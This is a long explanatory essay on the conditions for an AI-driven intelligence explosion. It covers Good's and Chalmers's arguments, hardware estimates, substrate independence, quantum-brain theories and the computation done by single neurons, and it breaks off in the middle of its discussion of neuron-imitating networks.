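# What an intelligence explosion requires: existing hardware, current AI techniques and the computation done by neurons

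## The argument for an intelligence explosion and what it assumes

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence that compresses years of advances into months or less. In the proposed mechanism, people build AI systems that are good at AI research, those systems help to build better ones, and the cycle repeats. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have written about the possibility since the middle of the twentieth century. For most of that time it was pure speculation, but it has become a practical matter. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that the leading companies aim to automate AI research itself.

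### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion and gave the argument its usual form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good held that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

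This argument has a gap, because a machine that can design one better machine gives only one improvement, and an explosion takes a long run of them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, states the implicit step, in which the first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than its maker at intellectual work, including AI research. The chain stalls if some system in it is no better at AI research than the one that built it.

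Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, also explained how he thought people would reach the starting point. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but the baby's ancestors had human form for only the last million. He inferred that the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a small percentage more than that. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. By 1965 he said only that it was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. His argument includes no dates, so the failed forecasts count against his sense of timing more than against his reasoning.

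B. V. Bowden argued on British television in 1962 that there was no reason to build a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but replied that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. His guess matters to the argument because it assumes that only a short distance separates ordinary human ability from something far beyond it.

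Good was less sure about hardware. He estimated that simulating every neuron, or nerve cell, in a brain would cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he expected that the machine would need an enormous number of parts working at the same time, as the brain does. But he added that neurons are unreliable, so the brain must carry a lot of redundancy and may perform far more operations per second than a computer made of reliable components would need. Much of the modern dispute about hardware is about this possibility.

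### Chalmers's premises

Forty-five years later the philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that a critic could see exactly what there was to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, works with three grades of machine. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. There are three premises:

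1. People will build AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after (the extension premise).
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after (the amplification premise).

Each of them includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers allows generous timescales, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades, though he thinks years would not be an unreasonable guess for the later steps.

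He gives two arguments for equivalence. The first relies on whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's function by simulating its parts. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that interact according to laws, that people will one day be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and that such a simulation is AI. The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. This argument does not require copying the brain, but it is looser than the first, since a critic can reply that evolution involved enormous luck or a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

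Whether the first AI can be extended into a more intelligent one depends on the method that produced it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point, making the copy of a brain more faithful does not make it more intelligent. Engineers might still run emulations faster or in large numbers, or learn from them how to build something else. Machine learning, in which a learning algorithm and data produce the system, looks extendible because researchers can improve the algorithm or train for longer.

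Amplification is Good's argument in the form of a mathematical induction. Let δ be the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator. If every system from there on can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then after enough generations there is AI++. The argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. This assumption could be false. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might yield a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded for ever, those gains come to about 21 per cent, which is too small to be an explosion.

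Chalmers thinks a thesis of this kind is plausible, partly because small differences between people seem to make large differences to what they can design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer where an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak support, because Turing worked at the start of a field, where one idea could count for a great deal. Chalmers ranks diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, meaning one that lies in the nature of intelligence. But he expects that if anything prevents an explosion, it will more likely be a motivational obstacle, in which people or machines could build the next system but choose not to.

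Two refinements in Chalmers's paper are relevant to later developments in AI. First, the argument needs only some capacity, such as programming ability, for which an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity, and other capacities people care about must rise along with it. Intelligence does not have to be a single measurable quantity. Second, the loop could in principle begin with a system well below human level overall, as long as it could improve itself or design a better successor. Chalmers doubted that such systems would appear. A machine that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at much else would fit the description.

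### Four assumptions behind a near-term explosion

Chalmers's premises leave a great deal open. The equivalence premise would be true if human-level AI arrived in the year 2200 on a kind of machine that nobody has yet imagined. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion within years, out of the AI systems that exist now, has to believe something more definite:

1. Conventional computers can carry out human cognition (the computability assumption).
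2. Enough computing hardware already exists to run it (the hardware assumption).
3. Current AI techniques lead to it (the techniques assumption).
4. AI systems that do AI research speed up their own improvement strongly enough to keep the process going (the feedback assumption).

If the equivalence premise has to come true within years rather than centuries, and by the route AI companies are taking, it becomes the three assumptions about computability, hardware and techniques. The assumption about feedback covers both the extension and amplification premises.

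Every version of the argument requires feedback. If human-level AI arrived but further progress in AI research then got harder as fast as the researchers improved, there would be no explosion. The world might still change a great deal, and AI might still reach superhuman ability through gradual improvement.

Computability is almost as basic an assumption, though the argument could survive if it partly failed. If the mind depends on a process that no computer can carry out, then emulating a brain on a computer is hopeless, and human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers considers the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that the brain uses quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. But Penrose allows that the brain is still a physical mechanism, and engineers could in principle build devices that use the same processes. These would be a new kind of machine, and existing chips would be of little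 use for that part of the job. It would be more damaging to the argument if something non-physical affected behaviour and nobody could emulate or manufacture it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not rule it out. It is also possible that some parts of human thought are beyond computers but AI research doesn't need them. A feedback loop confined to AI research could then still run, because the argument strictly requires only that machines can do the work that feeds back into better AI.

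The argument does not depend on whether a machine that reproduced human behaviour would be conscious or truly understand anything. Chalmers points out that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whatever went on inside them. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a perfect emulation of a brain might still lack a mind, though Chalmers disagrees with them.

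Hardware and techniques affect when an intelligence explosion could happen. If existing chips are too few or too slow, an explosion can't happen until manufacturers have built more. The delay would be short if they fell short by a factor of ten, but long if the factor were a million. If the requirement exceeded what physics allows, an explosion would be impossible. If current techniques stop short of human-level AI, an explosion can't happen until someone finds better ones. That delay is harder to estimate because discoveries can't be scheduled like chip production. In 2010, Chalmers considered software the biggest bottleneck. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

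Chips and algorithms are also partly exchangeable. A more efficient algorithm does the same work on fewer chips, and extra chips can make up for an inefficient algorithm. So "existing hardware is enough" means that existing chips are enough for some program that people either have or could plausibly find.

### Why the software-driven version needs existing chips

Early accounts of runaway progress often relied on faster hardware. In what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years of calendar time, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months, so the infinite series would finish within four years if physical limits allowed it. An intelligence explosion is logically independent of a speed explosion, since systems could become more intelligent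 without becoming faster, or the reverse.

Chan and colleagues separate AI's possible contributions to hardware from its contributions to software, which includes data, algorithms, code and the organisation of research. A feedback loop through hardware is typically slow because better chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a better AI system can start work on its successor almost immediately. They therefore focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which automated research accelerates progress through software alone while the stock of chips stays roughly constant.

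In this version, sufficient hardware is a requirement rather than a question of timing, because the stock is fixed by definition and has to be enough at the outset. It has to run the AI researchers, run their experiments and train the systems they design, all at the same time. One artificial researcher would not be sufficient, because the leading companies already employ thousands of human researchers, and AI systems would have to add a great deal of labour to make a real difference to the pace. Several recent models, as Ord describes them, define AI labour as computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it. With computing power held constant, all the growth has to come from efficiency. He adds that such a model strictly describes an efficiency explosion, since it yields more researchers or faster ones but not cleverer ones. Real developers could pursue both efficiency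 and intelligence, so he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

Chan and colleagues believe that the stock is already large enough. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is a word or a piece of one). For a researcher's working day, they substitute the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researchers, though they say this could be about ten times too high or too low. The assumption most open to challenge is that an AI system with an expert's skill will need about as much computation to run as today's systems. If its reasoning took a hundred times as many operations per token, the workforce would be a hundred times smaller.

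### Neurons and computers

The traditional way to check whether the hardware is sufficient is to look at the human brain, the one system known to be sufficient. It contains about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the textbook account of how neurons signal. A neuron has a cell body, branches (dendrites) that receive most of its incoming signals, and a long fibre (the axon) that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane maintain different concentrations of charged atoms inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and charged atoms flow in, causing a brief jump in voltage called a spike.

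The spike travels down the axon to its endings, which typically meet the dendrites of other neurons at junctions called synapses. A narrow gap separates the two cells. An arriving spike lets calcium into the axon's ending, which can trigger the release of chemical messengers called neurotransmitters. These drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the other side, opening channels that shift the voltage of the receiving neuron. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that shift in one number, the synaptic weight. A synapse may make its target more or less likely to fire, and its weight changes over time with the activity of the two cells.

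A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which through synapses. Biologists have had one for the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. A connectome leaves out much of what happens inside each cell, so turning it into a working model requires a rule for how the neurons behave. The simplest choice is the point neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs, applies one simple rule to the total and has no internal structure. In real neurons, dendrites may process signals before they reach the cell body. Real neurons also release chemicals, some of which, called neuromodulators, change how whole groups of cells respond and often spread well beyond a single synapse.

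The usual measure of a computer's power is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Each operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers stored as digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation. A computer also needs enough memory to hold the numbers and enough memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers move between the memory and the arithmetic circuits. If either is short, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network on the scale of a brain, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

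Creating an AI model from data, called training, and running the finished model, called inference, also require very different amounts of computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but needed about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, for its training. Hardware that could comfortably run a human-level system might therefore be inadequate for training one. Comparing a chip with an adult brain at work helps estimate the computation needed for inference, but gives little indication of how much training would take.

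### What the brain can show about hardware

Arguments from the brain to hardware tend to conflate three questions: how the brain works, how much computation it would take to simulate the brain, and how much it would take to match the brain's performance by other means. The answers to the last two can differ greatly. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more computation than doing the calculator's sums, and someone who wanted only the sums would have no reason to simulate the transistors.

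Carlsmith uses a comparison with bridge-building to explain what we can and cannot learn from the brain. Suppose the people of a town want to build a brick bridge across their river and need to know whether they have enough bricks. If the river already has a brick bridge, they can count its bricks. If the existing bridge is steel, they can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, they may learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how few would do, because nobody has investigated how efficient a bridge can be. Asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge is hardly meaningful until the person asking explains what the number is for.

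Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. This is an estimate of what would be enough, not of the minimum required, which he says is harder to establish. The gap between the two might sometimes be small. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told him that he expected there to be at least some tasks that the brain performs in a nearly optimal way and that use most of its resources. For those tasks, the amount of computation the brain does would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, and it would be hard to test without knowing what the best possible method is.

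The comparison also shows how to interpret a discovery that neurons do more computation than the standard picture allows. If the old bridge turns out to contain ten times as many bricks as the surveyor thought, the town can no longer be sure that 100,000 will be enough. But it may not need a million, since the builders may have been wasteful or may have faced problems, such as floods or poor mortar, that a modern engineer does not have. In the same way, extra computation inside neurons would more or less directly increase the computation needed for a faithful brain emulation. It would also weaken the brain-based argument that existing chips are enough, but it would show that they are too few only if there were some further reason to think that any machine with human abilities has to do the same extra work.

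## Whether cognition can run on something other than neurons

Most people who expect human-level AI accept substrate independence, the claim that materials other than living neurons can carry out a cognitive process. The phrase covers three claims of increasing strength:

1. A computer can in principle compute whatever the brain computes (computability).
2. The computation does not depend on its material, so a system made of something else can carry out the same cognitive process (material independence).
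3. A computer can do this at a cost somebody could afford (affordability).

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether AI could be conscious, draws nearly the same distinctions. It treats whether something can be computed at all and whether it is practical to compute as separate open questions. For an intelligence explosion to happen on existing chips, at least the abilities that AI research requires must be practical to compute on them. The best-known arguments for substrate independence don't show that they are.

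### From computability to cost

The usual starting point is the Church-Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in the 1930s. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules and never runs out of memory. According to the thesis, it can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. The thesis applies to brains only if their workings amount to such a procedure. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini uses the term "Church-Turing fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from the thesis alone that the mind is a computer.

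A better argument relies on the physical version of the thesis, that a Turing machine could simulate any physical system as accurately as anyone liked, given the system's starting state and the laws it obeys. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues from quantum mechanics, which underlies everything in the universe as far as anyone knows. A quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and a conventional computer can reproduce a quantum computer's results if it has unlimited time. The brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. Nobody has proved the physical thesis. *Physically-Relativized Church-Turing Hypotheses* (2008) compares it to the impossibility of perpetual motion, which was known from repeated experience before it became a law of physics.

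The argument from physics allows a computer unlimited time, which is a weakness for anyone interested in existing chips. A stronger principle, the extended Church-Turing thesis, limits the slowdown. *Computing over the Reals* states it this way: if a physical system computes something in time T, a Turing machine can do it in time Tᶜ, where c is some constant. This limit is still loose, because if c were 3, the thesis would allow a process of a million steps to take a computer 10¹⁸ steps. The thesis may also be false, since conventional computers apparently cannot simulate quantum computers efficiently. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) points to the massive amount of computation needed to simulate a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond. So someone can accept the argument from physics and still doubt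 that anybody will ever have enough computing power to simulate a brain.

Another objection is that nobody could write the simulation. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, agree that the mind is physical but argue that the necessary models are unobtainable. A quantum simulation of one brain would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings that exchange energy and information with them. They also doubt that a machine could learn the brain's abilities from data, because human behaviour is non-ergodic, meaning that the average along one history can differ from the average over all possible histories. They borrow an example from economics, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Average wealth across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, yet over many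 rounds almost every player loses about 5 per cent a round.

The point about particles would be decisive only if a simulation had to include them all. Weather forecasters simulate the air without tracking its molecules, and a brain simulation might also leave out most of the physics. The point about non-ergodicity seems to count against human cognition too. People manage to act in a changing world even though they learn from a limited past and have no guarantee that what they learned will carry over.

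Chandaria and colleagues mention one more way computability could fail. Hava Siegelmann, a computer scientist, showed that a neural network could compute functions that no Turing machine can if its connection strengths were real numbers with infinitely many digits. But synapses are noisy, and the noise would obscure all but the first few digits.

### Gödel's theorem and quantum brains

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 shows that human thought is not computable. For any set of mechanical rules for proving statements of arithmetic that includes basic arithmetic, one can construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "these rules cannot prove G". If the rules are consistent, they cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that a machine following such rules cannot prove their G, but a human mathematician can see that it is true, so no machine is equivalent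 to the mathematician. Penrose developed this argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994, and based his claim about non-computable processes in the brain on it.

Hilary Putnam gave the usual reply in 1960. The mathematician knows only that G is true if the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that the rules behind her own reasoning are consistent. Nobody knows this about themselves, and mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves. She could be equivalent to a machine whose rules are too complicated for her to identify or check. Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it on grounds like these. Even if it were sound, it would concern only an ability to recognise certain mathematical truths without ever making a mistake. AI research doesn't depend on that ability, since researchers find out what works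 by running experiments and are often wrong.

Penrose still needed a physical process that could do what computation supposedly cannot. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed one inside microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. In their theory, the proteins enter a superposition (a quantum combination of several states), and gravity collapses it in a way that no algorithm can reproduce. Contact with warm surroundings normally destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that decoherence in the brain takes between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds, whereas the relevant neural processes take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, at least ten billion times as long. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of superposition. They estimated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds for microtubules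 and suggested that ordered water around the tubes could extend this to the neural range. Chandaria and colleagues write that, on the mainstream view, the brain is a classical (non-quantum) system, and that the claims about microtubules are contested.

In 2015 Matthew Fisher, another physicist, proposed a better-shielded candidate, the spins of phosphorus nuclei. Spin is a quantum property that makes a nucleus behave like a tiny magnet. Clusters of calcium phosphate might keep spins in different neurons entangled (correlated in a way that only quantum mechanics allows) and so coordinate the neurons' firing. Agarwal and colleagues calculated in 2023 that entanglement between these clusters would last less than a second, though in smaller clusters it could survive for minutes. Experiments have since tested some preconditions of both theories. In 2024 Babcock and colleagues measured the ultraviolet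 fluorescence of microtubules and found signs of a collective quantum effect. The same year, Khan and colleagues reported that a drug that stabilises microtubules delayed the loss of consciousness in anaesthetised rats by about a minute. In 2025 Straub and colleagues found that two isotopes of lithium, whose nuclei have different spins, had different effects on how calcium phosphate forms in solution.

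None of these experiments tested whether quantum states help an animal to perceive, learn or solve a problem. The rat experiment doesn't require a quantum explanation, because an anaesthetic could act on microtubules in an ordinary chemical way. If the brain were a standard quantum computer, conventional chips could still simulate it in principle, but doing so might be impractical because the computation needed to simulate a quantum system rises exponentially with the number of particles. That much computation would be needed only to copy the brain's process.

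### Multiple realizability and neuron replacement

The classic case for material independence comes from Putnam. In the 1960s some philosophers held that each type of mental state is a type of brain state. Putnam objected that creatures with very different brains could share a mental state, an idea called multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as the common example. An octopus's brain is organised quite unlike a person's, but an octopus may well feel pain. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that such cases exist. His alternative was functionalism, on which a state counts as pain because of what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. Similarly, a titanium pump that does a heart's job is a heart. If functionalism is true, thought does not inherently require neurons.

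It is less clear whether real animals provide examples of the same mental state in different kinds of brain. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale have argued that philosophers compared mental states in broad terms but brains in fine detail. An octopus's brain has a good deal in common with ours if we describe it as broadly as we describe its pain, and its pain may differ from ours if we describe both in detail. An octopus's brain also consists of living neurons, so even a clear case of shared pain would not show that silicon could produce pain.

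In 1980, Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a thought experiment in which surgeons replace one neuron in a brain with a silicon chip that has exactly the same inputs and outputs. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before. The surgeons repeat the procedure until no neurons are left. Pylyshyn thought the person would probably go on speaking as usual. Chalmers uses a version of this thought experiment to argue that the person would also stay conscious.

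This works as an argument about behaviour if such a chip could exist. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta denies that an electronic chip would be enough. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* quotes her as saying that the perfect equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate". Engineers have built partial equivalents. In 1991 Mahowald and Douglas presented a silicon circuit that responded to injected current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the neocortex. In 2020 Keene and colleagues connected an artificial device to dopamine-releasing cells, and this hybrid synapse changed its strength in response to the dopamine. Each of these devices matches one or two of a cell's functions, but the thought experiment requires a chip that matches all the functions that matter.

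### How much of a neuron has to be copied

Cao argues that neurons have many such functions, and that the more precisely we specify what a component has to do, the fewer materials can do it. The brain's pinkish-grey colour, for example, has no function, yet probably no collection of green materials could do everything a brain does. Besides exchanging spikes, neurons respond to diffusing gases and to neighbouring cells that are not neurons, and they keep altering themselves. Evolution has also mixed their signalling up with their metabolism, so that ATP, the molecule that supplies a cell with energy, also carries messages between cells. A replacement would have to handle all this at the right speed and change with experience as the original would have done, and perhaps only something very like a neuron could.

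A commenter on *It's time to say goodbye to functionally equivalent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an emulator may have to include these extra processes, but that they don't threaten the computational theory of mind. This is right as a defence of computability, but it doesn't show that the simulation is practical, because each added process needs hardware to run on. Cao expects some simulations to need more time and space than are available.

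There is also an argument for simulating the brain in less detail. Chirimuuta, though a critic of the chip story, emphasises that living systems keep functioning despite constant disturbance. If a brain keeps working while its molecules are replaced, the patterns that matter may lie above the finest level of detail, and other materials might reproduce them. Cao doubts that descriptions at this middle level will be available. This disagreement is empirical, and much of the neuroscience of single cells bears on it.

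Her argument also concerns the whole collection of states and processes that make up a mental life in the real world. She is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific capacities in restricted conditions without neurons, because far fewer properties of the brain will matter, and she cites artificial neural networks that approximate parts of vision and hearing. AI research falls between these extremes. It takes much more than recognising objects in photographs, but tasks such as debugging a training run don't require hunger, a sense of balance or a childhood. How much her argument counts against the possibility of an intelligence explosion depends on how much of a whole mind AI research turns out to need.

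### Energy and biological computation

The philosopher Paul Thagard makes another argument against material independence. Processing information takes energy, he argues, and how a system obtains and uses energy depends on what it is made of, so information processing depends on its material. He admits that the argument isn't strictly deductive, because "depends on" may not carry over from one step to the next. His point is that the abstract theory of computation leaves out energy, time and space, which constrain any real thinker. For example, an animal that recognises a predator too slowly gets eaten. He cites an estimate that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain, running on conventional computers, would draw about half a gigawatt, 25 million times the brain's power use of around 20 watts.

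These are good reasons to treat affordability separately from the other two claims, but weaker reasons to reject material independence. Two calculators that get the same sums right are doing the same arithmetic even if one uses more power. Thagard concludes only that nobody should assume human thought will transfer to a computer, not that AI is impossible. The gap in power use also depends on the machine. IBM's TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip (one whose circuits imitate the layout of neurons), has a million artificial neurons and runs on 70 milliwatts. The half-gigawatt estimate is for a network the size of the brain's, and a machine with human abilities may not need one that large.

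Energy might matter more if competing for it were part of how the brain thinks. Daniel Dennett, influenced by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, suggested that neurons have to compete for energy and that this competition may be essential to intelligence. *Questioning computationalism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the obvious reply that programmers can simulate competition in software, and have done so for decades with genetic algorithms, in which candidate solutions compete to be copied.

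Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru combine several of these themes in a position they call biological computationalism. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), an article for the website Research in Estonia, they attribute three properties to computation in the brain. It is hybrid, because discrete events such as spikes and continuous voltages and chemical gradients shape each other. It is scale-inseparable, because the algorithm can't be separated from the hardware, and a change to an ion channel changes the computation. It is metabolically grounded, because the brain's limited energy supply influences what it can represent and how it learns. They conclude that in the brain "the algorithm is the substrate", and that a mind-like machine may need a new kind of physical system as well as better software.

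The evidence that neurons have these properties is stronger than the evidence that intelligence requires them. Digital computers already simulate continuous quantities by calculating them in small time steps, so the hybrid character of neurons is no barrier to computability. Scale-inseparability is a more serious problem, since a modeller who can't leave out any level has to simulate them all. But *Is the mind a program?* suggests that evolution may have mixed the levels just to save energy, because clean layers of abstraction take a lot of energy to run and natural selection reuses whatever is already there. An engineer with a larger power supply could keep the layers separate. *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a blog post, takes up the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why consciousness should require these properties when motor control does not. The same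 hybrid, energy-limited tissue moves our arms, and digital computers can move a robot's. Milinkovic and Aru accept that digital systems can become more capable, but doubt whether capability is enough for a mind.

### Intelligence and consciousness

Much of this dispute concerns consciousness. Searle doubted that an emulated brain would have a mind. His reason, as *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) puts it, was that a simulation reproduces the formal structure of a phenomenon without producing the phenomenon itself. He allowed that something other than a brain could have a mind, but held that any machine with one must share the relevant causal powers of a brain. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who thinks the biology of living things matters for consciousness, argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on AI's current path,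 but more plausible for AI that is more brain-like or life-like.

If they are right, some things about a brain do not survive simulation, but intelligence in the sense relevant here need not be one of them. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a model of a forest fire in which each square of a grid holds a 0, 1 or 2, for empty ground, an unburned tree or a burning one. The numbers spread across the grid as a fire would, but nothing gets hot, because heat is a physical product. Simulating intellectual work, however, can yield the same product as the work itself. A proof printed by a program that simulates a mathematician is valid if its steps are correct, as a person's would be, and a design from a simulated engineer can make a real chip faster.

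Cao agrees that it doesn't matter whether a chess computer shows its move on a screen or speaks it aloud, but she warns that this shows only that the output is independent of its medium, not that the process behind a human player's move could occur in another material. The difference is crucial for a theory of the human mind, but as Chalmers pointed out, only the outputs count for an intelligence explosion. Those outputs do have to arrive in time, since a machine that needed a century to answer each question would be useless even if it could compute every answer. A researcher's outputs over several years also include the effects of what the researcher learned during that time.

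Consciousness could still matter if some tasks required it. Chandaria and colleagues call intelligence and consciousness "in principle orthogonal", meaning that a system could have either without the other. They also find that the features that theories associate with consciousness overlap closely with those that general intelligence seems to need, such as sharing information widely within a system and monitoring its own states. This overlap may mean that capable machines will tend to become conscious, or that these features can function with or without experience. If some tasks did require consciousness, and digital computers could not be conscious, AI systems would keep failing at those tasks. Researchers could discover this by testing the systems, without first settling what consciousness is.

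## How much computation a single neuron performs

Cao and Chirimuuta disagree about how much detail a copy of a brain could leave out, and the answer depends partly on how much computation happens inside single neurons. A point neuron takes very little computation to simulate, because it only adds up its inputs and applies one rule. If a real neuron's dendrites also do a lot of computation on the inputs before they reach the cell body, a faithful simulation has to include it. Estimates of the computation needed to imitate a neuron range from a few thousand FLOP/s to about 20 billion. For the whole brain, the range is roughly 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ FLOP/s.

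### What happens in the dendrites

Inputs to a dendrite affect each other even if the dendrite is just a passive cable. An open synapse pushes the local voltage towards a fixed level, so once one synapse has moved it part of the way, a second one nearby has less effect than it would have had alone. Wilfrid Rall worked out the mathematics of such cables, starting in the late 1950s. As Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues explain in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025), he showed that the voltage differs from place to place in a neuron and that a brief input dies away as a sum of many exponential decays. A large dendritic tree also draws current away from the cell body, which makes the voltage there rise and fall faster.

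Many dendrites also have channels that open when the voltage rises and let in ions that raise it further. This can produce a dendritic spike, which may fade out within its branch or travel to the cell body and help make the neuron fire. Spikes from the cell body can also travel back into the dendrites. If one arrives at the same time as certain inputs, the neuron may fire a burst of spikes instead of a single one.

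NMDA receptors, which many excitatory synapses have, add another kind of interaction. They open fully only if the neurotransmitter glutamate has bound to them and the local voltage is already raised. The effect of one input therefore depends on whether nearby synapses are active, and a cluster of synapses active together can set off an NMDA spike, a local rise in voltage that lasts tens of milliseconds.

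Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel (2003) measured how much dendritic processing matters in a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex. They used two simple artificial networks to predict the cell's response to a wide variety of input patterns. One was in effect a point neuron, and it explained 82 per cent of the variance. The other added a layer of units for the dendritic branches, each of which applied its own rule to its own inputs, and it explained 94 per cent. Dendritic processing therefore affected the cell's response, but one extra layer captured two-thirds of what the point neuron missed. Carlsmith also cites Ujfalussy and colleagues (2018), who gave a different simulated pyramidal cell inputs like those in a living brain. A model that added up the inputs and applied a single rule for the whole dendritic tree predicted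 the cell's voltage with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded calcium spikes in the dendrites of human neurons. The spikes were largest when the input only just reached the threshold and smaller when the input was stronger. According to Shapira and colleagues, this lets a dendrite respond to either of two input pathways but not to both at once, an operation called exclusive-or. No point neuron can do this, because a point neuron fires whenever its total input exceeds a threshold. If each of two inputs exceeds the threshold alone, the two together must exceed it as well, so the neuron fires when it should stay silent.

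The recordings came from slices of tissue that surgeons had removed from patients, and the demonstration of exclusive-or relied on a model of the cell. Even if living human brains use exclusive-or constantly, simulating it takes little extra computation, because three connected point neurons can compute it.

Dendritic spikes are common. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded from the dendrites of freely moving rats and found five times as many spikes there as at the cell body during slow-wave sleep, and ten times as many while the rats explored. They suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy neural tissue uses. Carlsmith reasons that if this is true, the spikes must be important for something, since energy is scarce. But spikes can be frequent without performing complicated computation. Some may only boost signals from distant synapses that would otherwise fade on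 the way, which would make the neuron behave more like a point neuron.

### A deep network that imitates one neuron

The highest well-known estimate for a single neuron comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London. They measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. Their neuron was a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, with 1,278 synaptic inputs. They fed it random patterns of spikes, recorded its voltage and output spikes every millisecond, and trained networks to predict both from the inputs.

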